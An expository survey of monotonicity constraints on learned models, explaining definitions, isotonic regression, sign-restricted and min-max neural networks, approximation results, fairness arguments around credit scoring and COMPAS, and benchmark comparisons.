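# Monotonicity constraints on learned models for safety and fairness

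## What a monotonicity constraint is and why it is imposed

A monotonicity constraint restricts the direction in which a learned model's output can change when one of its inputs increases. A learned model is a formula that a computer fits to past examples. It takes inputs, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment record, and returns an output, such as the probability that the applicant will default. Under a monotonicity constraint on income, the predicted probability of default cannot rise when income rises and the other inputs stay the same.

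Credit is the standard example, but people hold similar expectations in many other fields. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) mentions hospital readmission, where predicted risk should not fall as a patient's age increases, and transport planning, where predicted trips should not fall as population density rises. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) adds the example of a drone that should slow down as it nears the ground. Ordinary training does not ensure that a model meets these expectations.

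### The definition

Write the model as f(x, z), where z is the input of interest and x stands for all the others. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, use the standard definition. The model is monotone (here, increasing) in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

If f is differentiable in z, this is the same as requiring ∂f/∂z ≥ 0 everywhere. A violation is a pair of inputs that differ only in z, where the input with the larger z receives the smaller output. Because the inequality allows equality, the output may be flat over any stretch of z, and a model that ignores z entirely satisfies the constraint. A strict version, with > in place of ≥, rules out both.

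A decreasing constraint reverses the inequality, and a modeller can impose one by flipping the sign of the input and applying an increasing constraint. The right direction depends on what the output means. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) models the probability of default, so it constrains the output to increase with the debt-to-income ratio and decrease with the FICO score (a widely used American credit score). A model that outputs a creditworthiness score would need the opposite constraints.

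Modellers usually constrain only some of the inputs, which is called partial monotonicity. In Koklev's five credit datasets, the constrained share ranges from 4 of 20 inputs to 41 of 64. As Sivaraman and colleagues point out, a model is jointly monotone in a set of inputs exactly when it is monotone in each one separately. For example, the change from an applicant with a salary of 30,000 and savings of 5,000 to one with 40,000 and 8,000 can be split into two steps, an increase in salary followed by an increase in savings. If neither step can lower the score, the two together cannot lower it either.

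If an input's categories have a natural order, such as "paid on time", "one month late" and "two months late", the modeller can number them in that order and constrain the number. Koklev checks that the numbering in each dataset matches the economic meaning, and puts no constraint on categories without an order. Wang and Gupta describe another method, which turns each category into its own yes-or-no input and constrains that. The outputs can also be ordered categories, such as bond ratings. Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018) survey the algorithms for that case in *Monotonic classification*.

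The definition applies only when all other inputs stay fixed, which is easy to forget. A model that is monotone in income can still give high earners worse scores on average if high earners in the data also carry more debt. Inputs also often change together. Suppose a model uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Raising income with the ratio fixed means that debt has risen too, whereas a pay rise increases income and lowers the ratio. A pay rise is guaranteed not to worsen the applicant's score only if the modeller has constrained both inputs, in opposite directions.

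### Three kinds of model

Most of the work on monotonicity concerns three families of model. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up:

g(E[y | x]) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p).

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for someone with inputs x, β is a constant, and g is a fixed increasing function that converts the outcome to a convenient scale (for yes-or-no outcomes, usually the log-odds). Since x₁ enters only through f₁, the model is monotone in x₁ exactly when the curve f₁ is, which anyone can check by plotting the curve.

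A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes u, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to it. Two common choices are the ReLU, max(0, u), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Neither function decreases as u increases, so the network's output can fall as an input rises only if some weights are negative. In an ordinary network, raising an input increases the outputs of some neurons and decreases those of others, and the net effect can differ between regions of the input space. A single plot of the output against z cannot show that the network is monotone in z, because the response to z may depend on all of x.

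Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is above 32,000, and returns a constant for each combination of results. The sum is therefore piecewise constant, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. Because the slope can't show whether such a function is monotonic, we have to use the inequality definition instead.

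### Why flexible models break obvious orderings

Even if default risk falls with income, a flexible model often fails to learn this from the data, for fairly ordinary reasons.

One cause is sparse data. People with eight late payments are much rarer than people with one, so the model has few examples to learn from in that range. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, observe that inputs associated with punishment tend to have such sparse tails. They also note that many real relationships flatten out, so that the eighth late payment adds less risk than the second. The true increase in risk is then small where the estimate is poor, and random error can easily make the model predict a decrease instead.

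Noise does similar damage even where data are plentiful. Archer and Wang, in *The Application of Monotonicity Constraints to the Back Propagation Neural Network Training*, attribute the erratic boundaries of trained networks to measurement errors and unrecorded causes. Two firms with identical balance sheets may have opposite outcomes because of something missing from the data, and a flexible network will distort its boundary to fit both. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, observed this effect on 666 credit card applications. As training went on, the network began to overfit, meaning that it fitted accidents of the training examples, and a measure of its monotonicity violations rose as well. The fully trained network misclassified 15.2% of the training cases and 24.6% of new ones. A linear model, which is always monotonic in each input, did slightly better on the new cases,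 misclassifying 23.7%.

Biased labels are a different problem, because more data will not fix them. Wang and Gupta give a toy example in which a model uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly a reviewer will score their résumé. The best-fitting curve dips in two places. The dip at the low end is overfitting. The dip at the high end is a pattern the model has correctly learned from the training data, where reviewers discriminated by age. A monotonicity constraint removes both dips, but removing the second may well reduce measured accuracy, because the test labels reflect the same discrimination.

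### Repairing a single curve

When there is only one input, a classical method simple enough to do by hand can impose the ordering. Suppose a lender sorts past borrowers into six groups, from fewest months overdue to most, and finds default rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.60. The last three groups contain 60, 30 and 30 people. The lender believes that risk never falls as payments get later, but the rate drops after the fourth group.

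Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the observed one. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) formulates this as minimising Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² subject to ŷ₁ ≤ ŷ₂ ≤ … ≤ ŷₙ, where yᵢ is the observed rate in group i, ŷᵢ is the fitted rate and wᵢ is the weight, here the number of people. The usual solution method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. As *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017) describes it, the algorithm moves up from the lowest group, finds the first neighbouring pair in the wrong order, replaces both values with their weighted average, and repeats until no such pair remains.

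In the example, the first pair out of order is 0.70 and 0.55. Their weighted average is (60 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.55) / 90 = 0.65. That still exceeds the 0.60 in the last group, so the procedure pools all three groups, which gives (90 × 0.65 + 30 × 0.60) / 120 = 0.6375. This is above 0.50, so the procedure stops.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
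| After the first pooling | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Final fit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.6375 | 0.6375 | 0.6375 |

Is it reasonable to overrule the data like this? Here, probably yes. If groups four and five had the same true default rate, samples of 60 and 30 people would still differ by 0.15 or more about one time in six. But the algorithm would pool the groups just the same if each held a million people and the drop were real, say because the lender offers easier terms to whoever is furthest behind. The ordering is an assumption that the modeller brings. What the procedure does guarantee is the best fit under that assumption: Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, showed that pooling gives the maximum likelihood estimates, that is, the ordered rates under which the observed counts are most probable.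 (They stated it for rates that fall.)

The method has several inventors. According to de Leeuw and colleagues, Brunk and then Ayer and colleagues published in 1955, while Constance van Eeden was working in Amsterdam on a more general treatment that became her 1958 dissertation. Researchers began applying monotonicity constraints to neural networks in the 1990s. Archer and Wang (1993), in *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints*, proposed constraining the standard training algorithm for two-class problems. In 1996, Sill and Abu-Mostafa proposed a penalty for violations. Soon afterwards, Sill's *Monotonic Networks* presented a network whose structure makes violations impossible. Sill believed it was the first academic model able to enforce monotonicity, but Archer and Wang had already done so with their constrained training algorithm.

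Isotonic regression does not extend well to many inputs, which is one reason researchers needed new methods. To apply the ordering to income alone, it needs borrowers who differ in income but match on everything else, and with twenty inputs, hardly any two borrowers match on the other nineteen. Researchers therefore have to build the constraint into the model itself.

### Reasons for constraining a model

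The oldest reason for imposing the constraint is statistical. When examples are few, a true assumption about direction can make up for some of the missing data. Sill's dataset had 196 corporate bonds, each with ten financial ratios and a rating from 1 to 16. The largest ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.65 on its training bonds but 5.56 on new ones, compared with 4.09 for a linear model and 3.43 for the best monotone network. The gain depends on the assumption being at least approximately right. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) makes this gain conditional on the constraint matching the true relationship. Sill and Abu-Mostafa suggest that a roughly monotone relationship is enough if the data are scarce and noisy, since a simpler model may gain more than it loses.

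Lenders also use monotonicity constraints because they must account for their decisions. Koklev notes that European data protection law requires firms to give meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated credit decisions, and that supervisors expect models to make economic sense. "Your debts were too high" is a poor explanation if slightly higher debts would have got this applicant approved. A constraint rules that case out and makes the direction of the model's response to a change predictable. It doesn't determine the size of the response, so a large monotone network is still largely opaque.

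Wang and Gupta argue for constraints on ethical grounds, using rules such as "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". They call the approach deontological because it restricts how a model may treat each individual, whatever the average results for groups. Their examples include parking fines that grow with the length of the offence and a rule that juveniles never receive a harsher penalty than adults for the same crime. Someone who imposes a constraint to reduce overfitting should drop it if a large, clean dataset contradicts it, but such data give no reason to drop a constraint imposed because violating it would be unjust.

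Finally, monotonicity constraints can keep a model from giving people bad incentives. If a further missed payment could improve a credit score, some borrowers would have a reason to miss one. Chen and Zhang raise a similar concern about sentencing, where punishing a misdemeanour more than a felony might encourage the worse crime. Preventing this requires a comparison between two inputs, which they call pairwise monotonicity and which goes beyond the definition above. In malware detection, a suitable constraint can also stop attackers from lowering a file's suspicion score by padding it with harmless content.

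### A guarantee and a good test result

Accuracy and AUC, the usual measures of a model's performance, reveal little about whether it is monotone. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks cases. In credit, it is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Both measures average over a test sample, so a reversal in a region with few cases hardly changes them. They are still the right tools for measuring how much a constraint reduces predictive performance. In Koklev's experiments, constraining boosted trees reduced their AUC by between essentially zero and 2.9%, depending on the dataset and the software.

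Testing for violations directly is better, but a finite list of test pairs can only show that those pairs are in order, while the definition covers every x, z and δ. Sivaraman and colleagues tested more of the definition. They trained small ReLU networks on four standard datasets, then used a solver to search the whole permitted range of the constrained input for a value that, when compared with the original data point, put the predictions in the wrong order. In the heart disease data, where they expected risk to rise with blood pressure and cholesterol, the solver found a violation for 88% of test patients when it varied cholesterol alone and 99% when it varied both inputs. In an income dataset, the figures were 20% for weekly working hours and 1.4% for capital gains.

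These percentages probably overstate the practical harm, since a point counts even if the reversal is tiny and the point it is compared with is unlikely to occur. But measuring accuracy did not reveal the violations. The heart disease network classified 85% of the test patients correctly, as did a corrected version with no violations.

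## Neural networks with sign-restricted weights

The heart disease networks that Sivaraman and colleagues tested could break the expected order only because some of their weights were negative. The oldest remedy is to forbid negative weights. A short proof shows that this guarantees monotonicity, but the restriction also rules out many monotone functions a modeller would want the network to learn. Most later work on these networks is aimed at making those functions learnable again.

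### Why non-negative weights are enough

Take a network with one hidden layer. Hidden neuron j computes uⱼ = wⱼz + (terms in the other inputs) + bⱼ and applies an activation function σ, and the output is f = c + Σⱼ vⱼσ(uⱼ). By the chain rule,

∂f/∂z = Σⱼ vⱼ · σ′(uⱼ) · wⱼ.

If the weights vⱼ and wⱼ are non-negative and σ never decreases, every factor in the derivative is at least zero, and so is the sum. In a deeper network, the derivative has one term for each path from z to the output. Each term is the product of the weights and activation slopes along its path, so the same argument applies. The constants bⱼ and c are not factors in the derivative, so they can take any sign.

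*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) proves monotonicity without using derivatives, so the proof covers ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, and activations that jump. Raising some inputs cannot lower a weighted sum with non-negative weights, and a non-decreasing activation cannot reverse the order of two sums, so every input to the next layer is at least as large as before. Repeating this step through each layer shows that the output cannot fall, however many layers the network has.

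### Keeping the weights non-negative

Gradient descent trains a network by moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and such a step can make a weight negative. Projection corrects this by resetting any negative weight to zero after each step. The more common method is to train an unconstrained parameter v for each weight and compute the weight as a nonnegative function of v.

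| Weight w | Slope dw/dv | Behaviour near w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| \|v\| | 1 or −1 | kink at zero |
| v² | 2v | slope vanishes at zero |
| e^v | e^v, equal to w | never reaches zero, and slows down as it approaches |
| softplus, ln(1 + e^v) | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) | much the same as e^v |

The slopes matter because the gradient that reaches v is the gradient for w multiplied by dw/dv. With softplus and v = −5, the weight is 0.0067 and the slope is also about 0.0067, so v receives roughly 1/150 of the gradient. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026) calls this region the shoulder and notes that the method does not keep weights out of it, at the start or later in training. A weight that drifts there barely moves again, even if a larger value would fit the data better, a problem that projection avoids.

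Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, prefer squaring weights to taking their absolute values because the square is differentiable everywhere, which they credit with better convergence. However, a squared weight that is exactly zero receives no gradient.

Non-negative weights also require a different initialization. In an ordinary network, the initial weights are random with mean zero, so the terms of a neuron's sum largely cancel. With non-negative weights, the terms do not cancel, so the sum grows with the number of inputs to the neuron. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) scales the initial weights so that their average is 1.4 divided by the number of inputs, which keeps the typical sum about the same in wide and narrow layers.

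### Leaving some inputs free

For partial monotonicity, the sign restriction can differ between inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give each input i an indicator tᵢ and apply this rule to the weights of the first layer:

- if tᵢ = 1 (increasing), use |w|;
- if tᵢ = −1 (decreasing), use −|w|;
- if tᵢ = 0 (free), use w as it is.

All later layers use |w|. A path from a decreasing input then contains exactly one negative weight, so the derivative along it is at most zero, while derivatives along paths from a free input can have either sign.

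This gives the free inputs only one unrestricted layer. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore describe a second layout, in which the free inputs first pass through an ordinary network, whose outputs then join the constrained inputs in the monotone layers. The ordinary network can be of any kind and complexity, provided that no constrained input enters it. If income entered it, for example, its effect could pass through negative weights, and the model would no longer be guaranteed to be monotone in income.

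### The convexity problem

With ReLU activations, non-negative weights make the network convex as well as monotone. A function is convex if its slope never decreases as the input rises. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function, because ReLU is itself convex and non-decreasing. Every layer therefore preserves convexity, so adding neurons or layers does not let the network represent non-convex functions.

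Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √x on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example of a monotone function that a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot approximate. Such a network computes a convex function g. Suppose g stays within e of √x on the whole interval. Then g(0) ≤ e and g(1) ≤ 1 + e. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so g(¼) ≤ ¼ + e. Since √¼ = ½, the error at ¼ is at least ¼ − e. This error cannot exceed e, so e ≥ ⅛. The straight line x + ⅛ has a maximum error of exactly ⅛, so it is the best approximation any such network can achieve, whatever its size.

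In credit scoring this is a serious defect, because many real effects level off. Suppose such a network predicts the log-odds of default, and a borrower's third late payment adds 0.8. Because the network is convex, every later payment must add at least 0.8. The odds of default must then rise by a factor of at least e^4.8, or about 120, between the second late payment and the eighth, even if the data show otherwise. The output is also convex in any free input that enters through the first layer with unrestricted weights. If age is such an input, the network can learn that risk is lowest in middle age, but not that it is highest there.

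Convexity is welcome in some fields and an unwanted side effect in others. For example, *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026) models elastic materials with networks that are deliberately both convex and monotone.

The simplest curve that levels off is min(x, 1), which rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. It is monotone but not convex, so the restricted network cannot produce it. An ordinary ReLU network needs just one hidden neuron:

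min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 0.3 at x = 0.3 and 1 at x = 2. It has two negative weights, one on x inside the ReLU and one on the ReLU's output, so its slope is (−1) × (−1) = 1 below x = 1 and zero above it. Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, and requiring them excludes this function and every other that depends on pairs of negative weights.

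A network with unrestricted negative weights is not guaranteed to be monotone. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits an ordinary ReLU network into two streams that each have only non-negative weights and whose difference equals the original output. Each stream is monotone and convex. Subtracting one from the other gives the network its flexibility, but also allows its output to fall as an input rises.

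### Bounded activations

Before ReLU became popular, most networks used activations with an upper and a lower limit, such as the sigmoid. The sigmoid is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so a network with sigmoid activations and non-negative weights can learn curves that level off, but it is hard to train.

Non-negative weights push sigmoid neurons into saturation, where the sigmoid's slope is close to zero and little of the gradient passes through. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a neuron in the second layer adds up only non-negative terms. With 128 inputs averaging 0.5 and weights averaging 0.05, the sum is 3.2, where the slope is 0.038, compared with 0.25 at zero. A few such layers in a row leave the early weights with almost no gradient. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) derives the same weakening of the gradient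 for monotone components inside language models.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, measured gradients in networks 128 neurons wide, using cos(x) + x as the target and averaging over 20 random starting points. In the sigmoid network with non-negative weights, the average gradient was 0.0019 with four layers and 0.00099 with ten. In the ReLU version, it instead grew from 3.54 to 3,311 because positive terms accumulated with nothing to limit them. The sigmoid network learned the function slowly, while the ReLU network could not learn it.

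Bounded activations also limit how large the output can get. Once every neuron in the last hidden layer is saturated, further increases in an input do not change the output. This may be harmless for a credit score, but it is a drawback in forecasting, where a trend may continue past the range of the training data.

### Minimum and maximum

Sill's network of 1998 gets around convexity by a different route. It computes many linear functions of the inputs, all with non-negative weights, and arranges them in groups. The network takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups:

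y = minₖ maxⱼ (w⁽ᵏʲ⁾ · x − t⁽ᵏʲ⁾).

Maxima and minima of increasing functions are increasing, so the network is monotone by construction. The maxima produce convex pieces and the minimum joins them into concave ones. For min(x, 1), two groups with one linear function each are enough, one equal to x and the other constant at 1. (Sill writes each weight as e^v, which is never exactly zero, so the constant would have a very slight slope.)

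Sill proved that these networks are universal approximators of functions on the unit cube that are continuous, monotone in every input and have bounded partial derivatives. The proof places a grid over the cube and gives each grid point its own group, containing a constant function equal to the target's value there and one steep function for each input. If a point x exceeds a grid point by a full grid step in some input, the steep functions keep that grid point's group from setting the output at x. The output at x therefore lies between the target's values at the two grid points that bracket x, and a finer grid brings those values arbitrarily close together.

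This construction would be impractical, because ten inputs with ten grid values each require ten billion groups. Sill needed far fewer in practice. The monotone bond-rating network with the lowest error had five groups of five functions, and its test error was 3.43. When Sill stopped the training of ordinary networks early, at the point of lowest error on held-out bonds, their test error fell to between 3.77 and 3.86. So early stopping accounted for most of the monotone network's improvement over fully trained ordinary networks, and the constraint accounted for the rest.

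Min-max networks are difficult to train. For any one example, a single linear function determines the output, and only that function receives a gradient. A function that is never active for any example therefore never changes. In *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, Igel (2024) attributes these networks' tendency to get stuck during training to such zero derivatives, and replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth, strictly increasing versions so that every linear function gets at least a small share of the gradient.

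Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use sign-restricted networks to prove that a physical system never enters an unsafe state. They introduce the Max-Monotone Network, which has its own universal approximation guarantee, and train it so that its output is low for every starting state and high for every unsafe one, and the system's motion never carries the output from low to high. Checking these conditions normally means examining a continuous space of states. But if the system and the network are both exactly monotone, the network's highest output reachable from a box of states is reached from the box's top corner, so one simulator run at that corner covers the whole box. The method also assumes that any state above an unsafe state is itself unsafe. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables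 and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

### How many layers a monotone network needs

In 2010 Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova extended min-max networks to partial monotonicity. They also proved that a sigmoid network with non-negative weights needs at most k hidden layers to approximate any continuous non-decreasing function of k inputs on a closed and bounded region, as Runje and Shankaranarayana restate the theorem.

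The proof approximates the function with a sum of steps. With one input, each step is a neuron that switches from 0 to 1 where the function reaches a given height, and a steep sigmoid approximates this switch. With two inputs, the function reaches height v along a curve. This curve slopes downward because the function increases in both inputs, so the function is above v where the second input exceeds some decreasing function of the first. The negative of that decreasing function is increasing, so a monotone network with one hidden layer can approximate the negative, and one more layer turns the result into a step. Each additional input adds a layer in the same way.

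An ordinary network can approximate any continuous function with one hidden layer, but restricting the signs of the weights can make more layers necessary. In an example adapted from Mikulincer and Reichman, a school admits applicants who score at least 1 on both of two tests. The network should output 1 for scores (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It has nonnegative weights and one hidden layer of threshold neurons, which output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ t and 0 otherwise. A neuron that is on at (1, 1) has w₁ + w₂ ≥ t, so either 2w₁ or 2w₂ is at least t, and the neuron is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2). Neurons that are on at (0, 0) are on for all scores, so they only add a constant. Any neuron that raises the output at (1, 1) above its value at (0, 0) therefore also raises it at (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the network cannot produce the required outputs.

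Mikulincer and Reichman proved that threshold networks with non-negative weights and four layers, three of them hidden, can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit cube, regardless of the number of inputs. However, if the function changes by at most L times the distance between two points, their construction needs (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons for d inputs and an error of ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 neurons for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten.

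These figures are upper limits from one construction, but some increase in network size is unavoidable. Mikulincer and Reichman also exhibit a monotone function that an ordinary threshold network can represent with a number of neurons polynomial in d, while any network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many even to approximate it to within ½. They derive this from a classic result about logic circuits, that some monotone functions need relatively few AND, OR and NOT gates but vastly more gates without NOT. The function is artificial, and nothing suggests that credit risk resembles it. Still, it rules out the claim that a monotone function is always easier to represent with a monotone network.

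### Mixed activations

Threshold neurons have zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent cannot train them, and sigmoids train badly. Runje and Shankaranarayana wanted the guarantee while keeping ReLU and its relatives. Their solution is to derive two further activations from the original ρ and to divide the neurons of each layer among the three:

- the original, ρ(u), which is convex;
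- its point reflection, −ρ(−u), which is concave;
- a bounded activation, equal to ρ(u + 1) − ρ(1) for u < 0 and to ρ(1) − ρ(1 − u) for u ≥ 0.

When ρ is ReLU, the positive half of the bounded activation is 1 − ReLU(1 − u), which is the formula for min(u, 1) above. The two negative weights are now inside the activation function, where they cannot break monotonicity, and the trainable weights stay non-negative. The design adds no parameters, though the modeller must choose how many neurons get each activation.

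Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate the difference with x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave on the left and convex on the right. A ReLU network with non-negative weights fits it barely better with 32 neurons than with 2, while the mixed version follows the curve on both sides.

Their approximation theorem covers any ρ that is increasing, convex, bounded below and zero at zero. Networks built from such a ρ, with at most k layers, can approximate any continuous monotone function of k inputs on a closed and bounded region. The proof uses only the bounded activation, which replaces the sigmoid in Daniels and Velikova's argument. In their experiments, however, the networks that trained most easily and scored best used mainly the unbounded activations and had far fewer layers than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not explain why the method worked.

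### Alternating the side that saturates

Sartor and colleagues gave a better explanation. They define an activation as saturating on the left if it approaches a finite limit as its input goes to minus infinity, and on the right if it approaches one as its input goes to plus infinity. ReLU saturates only on the left, and its point reflection, −ReLU(−u) = min(u, 0), saturates only on the right.

Their theorem concerns networks with non-negative weights, three hidden layers and non-decreasing activations that saturate on alternating sides (left, right, left or the reverse). Such networks can match any monotone function arbitrarily closely at any finite set of points. Choosing a fine enough grid of points shows that they are universal approximators of continuous monotone functions on a bounded region. They have the same four layers as the networks in Mikulincer and Reichman's result but do not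 need threshold neurons. The bounded activation in the 2023 design is also unnecessary.

The school with two tests shows why alternation helps. Let the first hidden layer use the reflected ReLU and the second an ordinary one:

h₁ = min(x₁ − 1, 0), h₂ = min(x₂ − 1, 0), output = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1).

For scores (1, 1), both h's are zero and the output is 1. For (2, 0), the surplus on the first test is cut off at zero, the shortfall on the second gives −1, and the output is 0. The same happens for (0, 2), and (0, 0) gives ReLU(−1) = 0. All the weights are positive. The right-saturating layer stops a strong score from compensating for a weak one, and the left-saturating layer cuts off everything short of a full pass. The general proof uses such layers to build, for each data point, a neuron that is on for exactly the points whose target value is at least as high as that point's. The output layer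 then adds up the steps from one target value to the next.

As a result, non-positive weights work better than non-negative ones in ReLU networks. Two consecutive layers with non-positive weights and a ReLU between them compute the same function as two layers with non-negative weights and a reflected ReLU, min(x, 0), between them. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 + min(x − 1, 0). If every weight in a four-layer ReLU network is non-positive, the signs cancel in pairs and the activations effectively alternate between ReLU and reflected ReLU. The network is therefore monotone and a universal approximator of monotone functions, while the same network with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions.

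This version is still awkward to train. With all constants at zero and non-negative inputs, every weighted sum in the first layer is zero or negative, every ReLU outputs zero, and no gradient gets through. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer whose weights have no sign restriction. They split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and compute

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

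The first term increases with x because W⁺ and σ preserve order. The second also increases because σ(−x) decreases with x and W⁻ reverses that. With ReLU, a connection with a positive weight responds only when its input is above zero, and one with a negative weight only when its input is below zero. Training can freely flip a weight's sign, which determines the side on which that connection saturates. In the gradient measurements above, this design's values stayed between 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether activations that saturate on neither side, such as the leaky ReLU (which keeps a small slope below zero), can yield universal approximators.

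### Results on the common benchmarks

Researchers usually compare these networks on five public datasets. Sartor and colleagues used versions of four of them with the following sizes. Loan Defaulter has 28 inputs, 5 of them constrained, and Heart Disease has 13, with 2 constrained. Blog Feedback, which involves predicting the number of comments on a blog post, has 280 inputs, 8 of them constrained. Auto MPG, on the fuel economy of cars, has 7, with 3 constrained.

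The fifth, COMPAS, also appears throughout the research on fairness. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records of people the tool had scored in Florida, along with an investigation arguing that the tool was biased against Black defendants. In the benchmark, a new model predicts reoffending within two years from 13 inputs, which do not include the tool's own score. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, whose setup later papers adopted, uses 6,172 people and requires predicted risk to increase with four inputs: prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions.

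The assumption behind that choice is probably true on average, but it is harder to defend as a rule for treating people. A conviction count reflects where the police patrol and whom prosecutors charge as well as what a person did, and the constraint guarantees that a longer record never counts in a person's favour, however it came about. Many people also think that courts should disregard juvenile offences after some years, and the constraint allows a model to ignore them but does not encourage it to. Because the outcome is recorded reoffending, the data share some of the same distortions and cannot show whether the rule is fair.

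Sartor and colleagues report the following test results, with the spread after each score. The first three columns give accuracy in percent (higher is better). The Blog Feedback column gives root mean squared error and the Auto MPG column gives mean squared error (lower is better for both). "Certified" is a network that a solver has checked for monotonicity after training. The lattice, scalable and expressive networks are others that guarantee monotonicity by design.

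| Method | COMPAS | Loan Defaulter | Heart Disease | Blog Feedback | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – | 0.176 ± 0.005 | – |
| Certified | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | 0.159 ± 0.001 | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 89 ± 1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 10.31 ± 1.86 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 86 ± 2 | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 13.34 ± 2.42 |
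| Min-max | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 75 ± 4 | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 10.14 ± 1.54 |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 89 ± 0 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 8.37 ± 0.08 |
| Scalable | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 4 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 7.44 ± 1.20 |
| Expressive | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 90 ± 2 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 7.58 ± 1.20 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 94 ± 1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 7.34 ± 0.46 |

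The newest network is best or tied for best in every column, but most of the margins are tiny. On COMPAS it beats the plain sigmoid network, essentially the method of the early 1990s, by 0.2 percentage points. If the test set holds a fifth of the 6,172 people, the standard error of an accuracy near 69% is about 1.3 points. The spreads in the table are much smaller because they mostly reflect differences between training runs, not which people were in the test set. The spreads are also not all comparable. Runje and Shankaranarayana's scores for COMPAS and Auto MPG match those in their own paper, where they trained each network ten times and reported the best five runs.

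Tuning seems to matter about as much as design. In the 2023 paper, a network with non-negative weights scored 67.3% on COMPAS and had an error of 0.168 on Blog Feedback. The corresponding row in the 2025 table lists 69.3% and 0.154, a larger difference than most of those between methods. The 2023 design's clearest achievement was its small size, with 2,317 parameters on COMPAS and 177 on Loan Defaulter, compared with 23,112 and 8,502 for the certified networks.

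Results from 2026 show no clear winner. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested a network that learns a separate increasing curve for every connection. It scored 69.6% on COMPAS, against 69.5% for Igel's smooth min-max network, but on Heart Disease it scored 89.6%, against 91.3% for a version of Igel's network. On Auto MPG its error was 6.7 ± 4.2, a spread too wide to rank it. Their tables omit the network of Sartor and colleagues. The results suggest that the original min-max design suffered mainly from poor training, since the smooth version outperforms it on COMPAS, Heart Disease and Auto MPG.

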